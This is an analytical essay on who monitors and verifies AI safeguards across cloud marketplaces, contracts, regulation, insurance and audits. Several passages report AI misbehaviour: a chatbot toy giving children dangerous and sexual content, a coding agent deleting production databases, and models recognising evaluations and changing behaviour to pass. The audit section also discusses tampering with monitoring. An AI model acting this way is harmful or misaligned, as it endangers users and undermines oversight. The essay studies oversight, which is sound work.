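Amodei's estimate that such safeguards are "maybe 20% real" in military use seems to be a guess at how much misuse shows in the text. He offered no measurement. The argument about identical text doesn't depend on his figure, but it doesn't show whether the right figure is 20% or 60% either, because that depends on what military users type, which outsiders don't know.

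### How far OpenAI's replies go

OpenAI published its replies before the memo leaked, in answer to Anthropic's public statement. They do meet some of the memo's points.

On human approval, OpenAI says that its cloud deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the device. That is a good answer for a drone that has to keep working when its radio link fails. It is weaker for a system with a reliable connection, where a model in a data centre could choose targets and other software could act on the choice. In that case human control depends on the contract, which requires it only where some law or policy already does. Amodei objected in the memo that Hegseth can change the Pentagon's policy on human control by himself. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The language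 OpenAI has published makes this clear for one Pentagon directive, which the contract cites by date. But the clause about human control carries no date, and a government lawyer could read it as referring to whatever policy is in force at the time.

The March amendment better addresses whose data the model is reading and how the government got it, because it names purchased data, the case that Amodei had worried about most. But the prohibition now depends on intent, which a filter can detect no better than it can detect where a table came from. The Decoder reports that lawyers told the Financial Times that words like "intentional" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that the government calls incidental.

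Only the cleared staff can learn about the circumstances directly. An engineer who sits with the analysts can ask where a dataset came from, and may notice if the answer is odd. How much this helps depends on how many such engineers there are, which projects they can see, and whether they can report a concern to someone outside the project. OpenAI's post covers none of this. The engineers are also there to help the government, and may find it hard to police a team they help every day. In early March, OpenAI's national security policy lead said that the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated", with three months set aside to settle technical mechanisms and deployment scenarios.

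OpenAI also says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. That may deter a breach, but only one that OpenAI could expect to find out about.

### Who watches when a cloud company sells the model

In ordinary commerce, providers often don't run the safeguard themselves, even for models they consider dangerous. When a customer buys a model through a large cloud marketplace, the host, the provider, or both may do the monitoring.

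| Marketplace and model | Who monitors for abuse | What the provider receives |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 to 5.2 | Amazon, which keeps traffic for up to 30 days and may have staff review it | No prompts or answers |
| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's proprietary models | Amazon, which keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks | No prompts or answers |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable 5 | Google and Anthropic, both with automated tools | Logged traffic, which the customer must agree to share |
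| Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI's models | Microsoft, with automated checks and some human review | No prompts or answers |
| Microsoft Foundry, Claude | Anthropic, which operates the model | All prompts and answers, which it normally keeps for 30 days for the Fable models |

The entry for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's service reflects Microsoft's terms as of May 2026, and the others reflect terms from around November. OpenAI told the public that running its own filters made its Pentagon limits enforceable. But when a bank buys an OpenAI model from Microsoft, the filter and reviewers are Microsoft's, and the model does not interact with any service that OpenAI operates. This isn't inconsistent, since the stakes differ, but in much of the market OpenAI depends on an intermediary, as Anthropic did.

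Claude on the same Microsoft marketplace works the other way round. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the service even when it runs on Microsoft's computers, and the Fable models run only on Anthropic's own infrastructure. So two customers who buy models through Microsoft can have different companies reading their flagged prompts.

Amazon has changed its rules on sharing data with model providers more than once. Under the terms of early June, AWS could compile classifier metrics and share them with the provider, but not the text itself. Claude Fable 5 arrived on June 9, and to use it customers had to let Amazon share their prompts and answers with Anthropic for 30 days. AWS told them that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". By November that arrangement had ended. AWS's *Data retention* describes the sharing setting as "legacy"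 and states that Amazon does not share content with model providers today. Anthropic still requires human review for access to the Fable models, but Amazon's employees now do it. The November terms for Amazon's European cloud no longer mention the metrics.

Anthropic therefore relies on Amazon to monitor requests carefully and act on what it finds. Anthropic also loses some of the advantage of seeing requests across services. If an attacker spreads requests over Amazon's service and Microsoft's, Amazon sees only part of the pattern and Anthropic sees only the rest.

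Google's documentation and Anthropic's seem to conflict. Google says customers who use Fable 5 must share their logged data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools analyse the data where it is stored. Securosis, a security research firm, noticed a similar conflict between Anthropic's and Amazon's statements in June and proposed the same explanation. Customers cannot tell from the public documents whether it is correct.

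### The teddy bear

Even a provider with direct access to its customers' traffic can miss a failing product. In November 2025, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, tested four toys with AI chatbots, all sold for children between 3 and 12. The worst was Kumma, a $99 plush bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

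Kumma told the testers how to light a match and where to find knives. AFP reported that when they brought up "kink", it went into detail and asked about the user's sexual preferences. Some of this came out only in conversations that lasted more than ten minutes, and in some cases up to an hour. A quick check before launch might well have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days. It told Fox Business that its rules against sexualising or endangering minors apply to every developer on its platform, and that "we monitor and enforce them". The suspension came after the consumer group's report, and OpenAI gave no indication in its statement that its own monitoring had found the bear first. The monitoring may have missed the conversations, or OpenAI may have flagged them and not yet acted.

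Part of the explanation may again be that text leaves out circumstances. A conversation about sexual preferences is not obviously a violation if an adult is having it, and GPT-4o could not see who was holding the bear. But OpenAI has a weaker excuse here than in the military case, because a toymaker's instructions to the model would normally make clear that it is speaking as a toy. The testers needed no access to OpenAI's systems, only the product and a long enough conversation with it.

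One case can't show how often OpenAI's monitoring fails, because a developer that OpenAI catches quietly doesn't make the news. The case does show that a provider can enforce its rules only on its own model. FoloToy withdrew its whole range of AI toys and began a safety audit, according to CP24 (2025), and later changed the bear. By the time of AFP's report, FoloToy's website listed the bear as running on a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese technology company ByteDance. OpenAI's limits no longer applied to the bear, and OpenAI could no longer see its conversations.

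### What it costs the customer

Customers lose some confidentiality when the provider does the monitoring, and some objected strongly when this happened with Fable 5. Many regulated firms had chosen Amazon's service because model providers never saw their data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that companies had to add Anthropic to their lists of data processors and revisit contracts and privacy records. American health organisations need a specific agreement with a firm before giving it patient data, and some had one with Amazon but not with Anthropic. A German user called the data-sharing condition a deal breaker. Even Microsoft, which sells Claude, restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the policy, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. In July,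 InfoQ (2026) quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, would not allow Claude through Microsoft's marketplace. Some of this evidence comes from anonymous Reddit comments, which don't show how common the objection was, but the legal problems they describe are real.

Both providers have looked for a compromise, and both give up some of what they could have checked. Under Anthropic's scheme for customers who want to store the monitoring data themselves, Anthropic runs the detection, but warnings go to the customer, whose staff decide what they mean. This suits a bank worried about a rogue employee or stolen credentials, but it is a poor way to catch a customer that is itself breaking the rules, because that customer receives the warnings.

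OpenAI keeps a little more of the safeguard for itself. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system in August in which automated checks look across related requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls, or under encryption keys that OpenAI's staff do not have. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. It can suspend an account on that basis, but it can't tell a real violation from a false alarm unless the customer chooses to share the text. An innocent customer has good reason to share it, so a refusal might be evidence of a violation, though lawyers at an innocent bank may also refuse.

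The other drawback is dependence on the provider, which can update a filter at any time and so change what a customer's product does, possibly overnight. Customers on Amazon's service had a more complete interruption on June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch, when Anthropic asked Amazon to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in all regions. InfoQ reports that Anthropic cited a US export control directive, and older Claude models kept working. Amazon now offers Fable 5 again, but a hospital that had moved its note summaries to the new model that week would have had to move them back with no notice. Anthropic could request the cutoff even though it was not running the model on Amazon's service, so having the host run the safeguards would not have prevented the interruption.

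The access that lets a provider check its safeguard also lets it interfere with a military buyer's use of the model. Anthropic defended itself in court by showing that it could not access Claude once the Pentagon had it. OpenAI could not make that defence, since it runs the filters and can change them during an operation. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI anyway, which suggests that it objected less to a supplier having this control than to a supplier refusing to accept "all lawful uses".

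## The view that the firm closest to the use should hold the safeguard, under contract

The firm closest to the use often knows the circumstances behind a request, while a model provider's filter usually has access only to the request itself. FoloToy knew that a child would be holding its AI teddy bear. A hospital knows whether the person asking about a dangerous dose is a pharmacist, and whether a doctor reads each AI-generated summary before anyone acts on it.

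Under the second view, the integrator or deployer would therefore set the filter's threshold, decide where a person must approve an action, and choose what to log. The contract would make that firm pay if the safeguard fails. In the earlier inequality, this raises L, the intermediary's loss on discovery, until the firm no longer gains by neglecting the safeguard. The principal doesn't need to understand the filter or watch anyone run it, and can hold one firm responsible.

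A contractual safeguard works only if someone discovers the failures. A hospital will probably learn of at least some bad summaries because its own patients suffer from them. Anthropic also had a contract with clear limits, but a breach would have harmed people it had no contact with, inside systems it could not see. The case for contracts is therefore much stronger for a downstream principal such as the hospital than for a model provider trying to restrain its customers.

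### What cloud computing settled on

Customers and suppliers have had a similar argument before, over traditional outsourcing. According to an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq of contracts for AI agents (systems that take actions as well as producing text), the supplier answered for its subcontractors. It had chosen them and charged for the combined service, and the customer did not have to pursue a firm with which it had no contract.

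When suppliers moved to the cloud, some argued that a failure at a big cloud company was more like a power cut than a subcontractor's mistake. They asked to exclude cloud downtime from their service commitments, or to pay customers only what the suppliers recovered from the cloud company. Customers refused, so suppliers managed the risk with backup systems, insurance and higher prices. The industry settled on shared responsibility, in which the cloud company answers for the infrastructure and the companies using it answer for what they build on it. This took years, and many companies kept critical work off the cloud in the meantime.

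AI suppliers now make the same argument about models, and they have a better case. A data-centre outage is obvious, and a second data centre can run the same software. A model, however, does part of the work that the customer is paying for. Mondaq gives the example of an agent that reads a complaint, checks the account, issues a credit and updates the record. If the provider retunes the model, the service stays up but the agent may start deciding differently. Nobody will know unless somebody compares its decisions before and after, and a backup model from another company would not decide in quite the same way either.

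Mondaq proposes dividing the promises according to what the supplier controls. An integrator can't reasonably guarantee every judgement the model makes, but it can promise to restrict what the agent may do, protect the customer's data and keep a record. It can also agree to tests of how often the agent gets the right result.

### What each clause verifies

A warranty is a promise that something is true, and the customer can claim damages if it isn't. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises customers to obtain warranties that an AI tool's outputs are accurate and free of known biases, and that the tool has no known vulnerabilities. Signing these warranties doesn't verify the claims, and because they cover only known biases and vulnerabilities, they favour a supplier that never looks for any. A warranty that the supplier tests for bias is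 better, since the customer can ask for the results.

An indemnity obliges the supplier to cover claims that third parties bring against the customer, such as a lawsuit by an injured patient. Suppliers often refuse to indemnify customers for inaccurate outputs. National Law Review suggests using that refusal to negotiate for error detection or human review, which may be worth more to a hospital than the indemnity. A liability cap limits what the supplier pays, whatever it promised elsewhere in the contract. Some contracts set a "supercap", a higher limit for particular harms such as data breaches.

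Audit rights can verify something only if the customer uses them, and Chen and Anwar noted that customers seldom do. An audit's value also depends on who pays the auditor. National Law Review's *Pre-Contract Due Diligence and Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements* (2026) warns that a customer may be unable to inspect subcontractors directly, including the firms that supply content filters. It advises customers to test guardrails and not take them "on faith". A right to test is probably the most valuable clause a hospital can get. It would let the hospital send the fifty prohibited requests described earlier without breaking the supplier's terms.

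A customer can partly check a promise to give notice of model changes. The hospital can send the same hundred notes through the tool every week and look for unexplained differences in the summaries. Notice is still useful because it lets the hospital run the comparison before the new model reaches patients. Mondaq adds that a contract can let the customer suspend the affected function until it approves the change.

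A flow-down clause obliges the integrator to impose the same duties on its own suppliers. The hospital usually does not see the contracts that would show whether the integrator did so. An integrator that buys model access on standard terms may have no power to impose those duties, so it can sign a clause that it cannot carry out.

Log access comes closest to showing that a safeguard ran. With records of individual calls, the hospital could count how often Microsoft's filter returned an error and let the text through. The supplier produces the logs and may leave calls out, but the hospital can catch some omissions by keeping its own count of requests. Access matters most after something has gone wrong. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) notes that investigating an incident with a third party's model may depend on a contractual right to its technical records.

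Exit rights let the customer leave with its data, and sometimes with a refund and help in moving. They raise L by putting the supplier's future income at risk, but they don't verify the safeguard. A hospital that has built its whole workflow around one tool may find it too expensive to leave.

### How contracts hide the risk

Integrators often tell customers that they can't accept a commitment because they don't own the model. This is partly true, since they may not know when the provider will retune or retire it, and often learn of a change when everyone else does. But a blanket disclaimer leaves the hospital, which has no contract with the model provider, without a remedy for the component that writes its summaries. National Law Review argues that customers should strike such disclaimers because the integrator at least chose the model. A large customer might get direct rights from the provider,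 but most hospitals probably lack the bargaining power.

If a clause caps the customer's remedy at whatever the integrator recovers upstream, the customer's protection depends on a contract that it did not negotiate and probably can't read. The integrator also has little reason to bargain hard for better terms in that contract.

Other risks come from facts the contract leaves out. If the hospital's contract doesn't require a list of subcontractors, the hospital may not know that a separate firm runs the filter, so it can't ask that firm for test results or notice when the firm has a security breach.

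The supplier may also replace the model after the hospital has approved the tool, leaving the hospital with a product it has not tested. Legal 500 warns that existing agreements may not give customers adequate notice of a substitution or a meaningful right to assess it.

Features added after the review cause similar trouble. A tool approved for summarising notes might later be able to write to the patient's record or search other records. The supplier may present this as a free improvement, and it may be one, but an error that a doctor would have spotted in a draft summary is more dangerous once the tool has entered it in the record.

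### A $10 million loss

The following figures are invented. A model provider retunes its model, and the hospital's summaries begin to omit some drug allergies. The hospital pays $10 million in settlements and other costs before it finds the cause. Its contract with the integrator caps the integrator's liability at $1 million. The integrator's contract with the cloud host caps the host's liability at $500,000. The host's contract with the model provider caps the provider's liability at twelve months' fees, which come to $120,000 for this hospital's use. Each buyer claims the maximum from its supplier, which pays without dispute.

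| Firm | Share of the loss under the caps | Share if remedies are also limited to upstream recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $9,000,000 | $9,880,000 |
| Integrator | $500,000 | $0 |
| Cloud host | $380,000 | $0 |
| Model provider | $120,000 | $120,000 |

The hospital bears 90% of the loss, and the provider, whose change caused it, bears 1.2%. The provider has other customers, so a bad update would cost it more than $120,000 in total. But if the update caused the same loss at 200 similar hospitals, the provider would pay $24 million of the $2 billion in losses, which is still 1.2%.

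The last column shows what happens if the integrator and the host each promise to pass on only what they recover. The provider's $120,000 passes through them to the hospital, and neither firm loses anything. Either could have tested the new model before passing it on, but neither had a contractual reason to.

The host's cap also makes it cheaper for the host to neglect its own filter. If neglect saved the host the $200,000 a year assumed earlier, and discovery cost it only the capped $500,000, neglect would be profitable on average unless the yearly chance of discovery exceeded 40%.

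The hospital could ask for a supercap of $5 million. The integrator would then owe $5 million, recover $500,000 and bear $4.5 million itself. That would be a strong incentive for a large firm. A small one might go bankrupt, and the hospital would recover only part of the money unless an insurer covered the integrator's liability.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Legislation can require a model provider to disclose information that a hospital or small integrator could never get by negotiating. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for both the firm that puts a system on the market and the firm that supplies a general-purpose model. In the hospital's chain, the integrator would usually be the provider of the system and the model's developer the provider of the model.

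Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, a model provider must give firms that build on its model enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. The provider must keep this documentation up to date but may protect trade secrets. It must also keep a detailed file on training, testing and evaluation results, which regulators can request. An integrator therefore has a right to a description of the model but no clear right to its test results. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from both duties. According to TechTarget's *How the AI Executive Order shifts vendor management strategies*, these rules have applied since August 2025, the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

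The rules on changing hands are in Article 25 and concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. As the European Commission's *Article 25* explains, another firm becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it does any of these things:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently;
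- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A hospital that used a general-purpose chatbot to screen job applicants would probably meet the last condition. It would then have to satisfy requirements written with software companies in mind. Separately, fine-tuning a general-purpose model, meaning training it further on one's own data, makes a firm the model's provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

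The original provider of a modified system is no longer considered its provider but must help the new provider. A July 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing, which is close to what a careful customer would ask for in a contract. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier can therefore avoid the duty with one sentence in its terms, much as integrators do with the model disclaimer.

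Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, and the amended text lists AI models among those components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and assistance that the system's provider needs to comply. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. The parties still negotiate the details, so a small integrator may get little more than the supplier's usual documentation.

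Most of this is not yet binding. Leaseurope (2026) reports that the same amending regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products. Article 25 belongs to the high-risk chapter, so its duties should follow those dates. The Act's transparency duties under Article 50 have applied since August 2, 2026, as COBALT notes. The amending regulation also added two prohibitions, which start on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A European integrator can already demand documentation about the model, but its customers must wait until December 2027 or later for the rules on high-risk systems.

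The roles the Act defines may not fit every AI value chain. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real chains are often far more complex and change faster than those roles.

Colorado will introduce a narrower duty in January 2027. TechTarget reports that developers of certain automated decision systems will have to document known limitations, appropriate human review and material updates for the organisations that use those systems.

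### Federal contracts in the United States

The US government has more bargaining power than almost any other customer, so its terms give an idea of how much a buyer can get. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to collect information from suppliers on whether their language models were truthful and politically neutral. According to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025), the office acknowledged that an agency buying through a reseller would depend on the model developer's willingness to cooperate.

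The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, went further. On March 6, 2026, three days after the date of the Pentagon's formal designation of Anthropic, it proposed a clause that would have given the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred suppliers from letting their systems refuse requests because of the suppliers' own policies. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the March draft also made the main contractor responsible for every AI firm in its supply chain, even those it had no contract with. After strong criticism from industry, a June draft dropped the licence and the ban on refusals.

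The final clause took effect on October 19. It applies when the government buys a system in which a language model is a material feature and puts government data into it or gets government data out of it. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes its main deadlines. The contractor must give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model. If it hears that a provider is retiring a model, it must report this within five business days. It has 72 hours to report a material violation or a security incident affecting government data. It must also pass on certain duties to subcontractors that handle the data.

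The contractor remains responsible even if it doesn't control the model, so the government has largely rejected the disclaimer that integrators give their other customers. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) adds that the clause overrides the contractor's own commercial terms. A contractor that can't get matching terms from its model provider has to accept the uncovered risk itself, raise its price or stay out of the market.

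The clause is weaker on checking. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors need only use best efforts to investigate their subcontractors, and Legal 500 notes that they may show those efforts with the subcontractors' own written statements and existing certificates. The government does, however, get an audit trail summarising the steps a system recorded when it retrieved documents or took actions.

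The June draft would have let the government test models without warning, using its own undisclosed benchmarks, though only for political bias and truthfulness. The final clause replaced the detailed rules on bias with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity, and probably removed the testing right too.

The clause also protects data more than it protects people from bad outputs. A subcontractor that filtered federal prompts would be handling government data, so the flow-down duties should apply to it. It would have to keep the prompts secure, but it could meet that duty with a filter that missed most of what it was supposed to block.

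### What insurers will cover

Insurance can pay a loss that exceeds an integrator's cap or its bank balance, but it can also weaken the integrator's incentive, because the insurer bears part of L. To avoid this, the insurer has to check the safeguard itself or charge more to firms without one.

Some insurers offer such policies. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI threat. They list a policy from Armilla with limits of up to $25 million and an audit-linked policy from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company for up to $50 million. Munich Re has backed AI suppliers' performance guarantees since 2018. Insurers took a visible position on 461 of the 1,430 pairings of product or exclusion with threat, and claimed to cover the threat in 52.7% of those 461. Leung and colleagues treat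 this as an upper bound, because they counted a risk as covered if marketing material named it, whatever the policy wording might say.

Other insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the US market, issued three exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. An integrator whose policy has that exclusion could not claim for a patient harmed by an omitted allergy. The insurer Berkley offers an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), that exclusion extends to a policyholder's failure to identify content that a third party made with AI.

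Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, but few policies seem to contain them yet. Older policies that don't mention AI may still pay, though it is hard to say how often. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* notes that insurers have little claims history on which to base prices.

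An insurance policy that covers AI can also pay for much less than its buyer expects. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy may include only $500,000 for AI claims. With such a policy, the hospital's share of the invented loss would fall only from $9 million to $8.5 million. The article also describes a coding agent that deleted a software company's production databases using access it already had. Cyber policies generally assume an intruder, so they may not cover such a loss.

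Bloomberg Law reports that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. An integrator that replaced the model without telling its insurer could therefore lose its cover just as its own testing went out of date. An insurer with such a clause has a financial interest in which model is running, but it may not ask until somebody makes a claim.

Insurers find it hardest to cover a failure that affects many customers at once. They normally rely on losses being independent, so that everyone's premiums cover the few customers who have losses. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, cited in Infosecurity Magazine, said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error. Some insurers already exclude such events, and Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the accumulated losses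 across insured firms. The faulty update at 200 hospitals would be such an event, so a hospital with an AI policy might still recover nothing from its insurer.

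## The view that independent auditors should check the chain

Under the third view, the firms that run safeguards now keep running them, and outside auditors check those firms and publish their findings. Independent audits would make it easier for insurers to price AI risks and for hospitals to choose tools. Audits also raise p, the chance in the earlier inequality that somebody discovers neglect. If an auditor visits once every five years and would find a neglected filter half the time, audits alone make p 10% a year, well above the 4% at which neglect stopped being profitable for the intermediary in the first example.

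### Why the model comes first

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for auditing. Outsiders can't judge an AI developer's safety claims from what it publishes, because many important details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. Some should stay confidential, since they would help people trying to get around the safeguards. The developer's own safety staff can see everything, but they work for a firm that wants to release its model soon. An outside auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could see the details and publish only the conclusions, as financial auditors do.

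They want to start with the companies that train the most capable models, and set aside firms that only integrate or deploy somebody else's, because an improvement to a model helps every product built on it. They also argue that an audit of a downstream firm is fully credible only if an auditor has examined the underlying model too. An auditor who can see only the integrator's work might run a thousand notes through the hospital's summarising tool and find few errors, without learning that the model has a weakness those notes didn't trigger or that the provider is about to retune it.

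An audit of the model is not enough either, because an integrator can build a bad tool on a good model. Brundage and colleagues accept this and want separate assessments of how systems behave in particular high-risk settings. The hospital would therefore need at least two audits, and perhaps a third for the cloud host's filter. The model's audit is the easiest to pay for because hospitals can share the cost. If it cost $1 million and 200 hospitals relied on it, each would pay $5,000. A hospital would have to pay the full cost of an audit of its own settings.

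This plan is less useful to a model provider that wants to check its customers. Anthropic needed someone to look for breaches inside the Pentagon's systems. An auditor with security clearances, acceptable to both sides, might have done this by reading the classified logs. But the Pentagon would have had to let the auditor in, and it was already objecting to a supplier's limits on lawful use.

### Four levels of assurance

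Brundage and colleagues propose four levels, so that readers of an audit know how much to rely on it.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can find | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months; the ability to query several versions of one system with its filters on or off; some internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities, basic failures of safeguards, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
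| 2, moderate | Several months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews with staff | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
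| 4, very high | Continuous presence; several independent teams, surprise inspections, logs that reveal tampering | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

A level 1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A level 2 auditor might report reproducing the company's own tests and confirming that it followed its release rules for one model. Both findings are useful, but a hospital couldn't use either to learn whether a filter ran on its requests on a given day.

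Audits at levels 1 and 2 are better at catching carelessness than deceit. A level 1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and a level 2 auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively lying. The 10% in the example above is therefore optimistic if the intermediary is hiding its neglect. Deliberate concealment becomes hard only at level 3, where Brundage and colleagues want somebody other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

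They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to become practical by mid-year. They thought level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI, and level 2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art.

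Deeper access also makes auditors more attractive to thieves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest precautions such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices.

### What different checks can reach

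Auditors may read documents, test the model, test the finished product or inspect records of its use. These methods give different evidence on whether a safeguard exists, runs and works.

Documents can show that a safeguard has been specified and that someone is responsible for it, and a careful reader can find weak arguments in them. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of its models and found the evidence clearly presented and reasonably complete, but thought that some conclusions about the reliability of monitoring might be overconfident. An auditor can reach that judgement without running the monitoring, but would need evidence beyond the report to learn whether the monitoring ran.

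The auditor can test the model by sending it prompts directly, counting how often it refuses prohibited requests, and switching the developer's filters on and off to measure how much they add. The results are evidence that the developer's safeguards work in the version tested. The tests don't cover the host's filter or the integrator's instructions, and the model deployed at the hospital may be a different version. At level 2, the auditor compares statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the one in use. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass.

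Testers can check the deployed system through the same product that a doctor or a child would use, as U.S. PIRG did with the teddy bear. This shows whether the model's training, the filters and the integrator's instructions work together on the requests tried. It can't show that these safeguards were still running a week later, or that another customer has the same settings. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit may cover a company's best-behaved product and miss a riskier one. An uninvited tester may also break the supplier's terms. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers, and that some had suspended researchers who reported flaws.

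Live records, such as logs of individual requests, are the best evidence that a safeguard ran, because they cover the calls nobody thought to test. But the audited firm usually writes these records, which is as much a weakness for an auditor as for a hospital with a contractual right to see them. An auditor could also have clinicians read a sample of what the host's filter let through, to estimate the filter's miss rate.

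### Short visits and uneven power

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in December 2025 had only the same access as ordinary users. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, usually under a confidential contract, and companies often updated their systems without letting the evaluators assess them again.

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary pledge that President Trump unveiled. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. An evaluator could arguably satisfy that wording by querying a model for a few days, which would fall short even of level 1.

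Outside evaluators sometimes get only a few days with a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received four days. It made the disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for reporting the conditions of an evaluation, which advises that independent evaluations often need at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

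Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, said this was because the companies have "all the bargaining power". If an evaluator insists on better terms, the company can withdraw its access and look for a less demanding evaluator. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall". No common rules determine what evaluators may see or what their reports must include.

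Anthropic offered deeper access in mid-September, when it announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture also has a deal with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and the two firms' press releases didn't address the possible conflict of interest. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that relying on them for model access and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Other industries have better evidence on whether such ties change what auditors report.

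### Making audits compulsory

Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be. Illinois had already passed such a law in July when NPR reported that none existed. It requires leading AI companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to have independent auditors confirm each year that they follow those plans, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The audits do not start until January 1, 2028, and the state can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). A company with a weak plan could pass the audit by following it. New York's legislature had approved a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the law during negotiations.

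The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by requiring two kinds of outside check, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue would undergo a yearly audit of compliance with their own published framework, which would also have to meet federal minimum requirements. Developers with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to retain a federally licensed "independent verification organization", which would continuously assess whether their safeguards were adequate and could see unredacted records at any time. If the organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model.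 Each violation of these duties could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

This is much closer to the access that Brundage and colleagues want. But "catastrophic" means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a specified kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping control, so the hospital's missing drug allergies would not count. The bill also covers only developers, leaving integrators, hosts and deployers to other laws.

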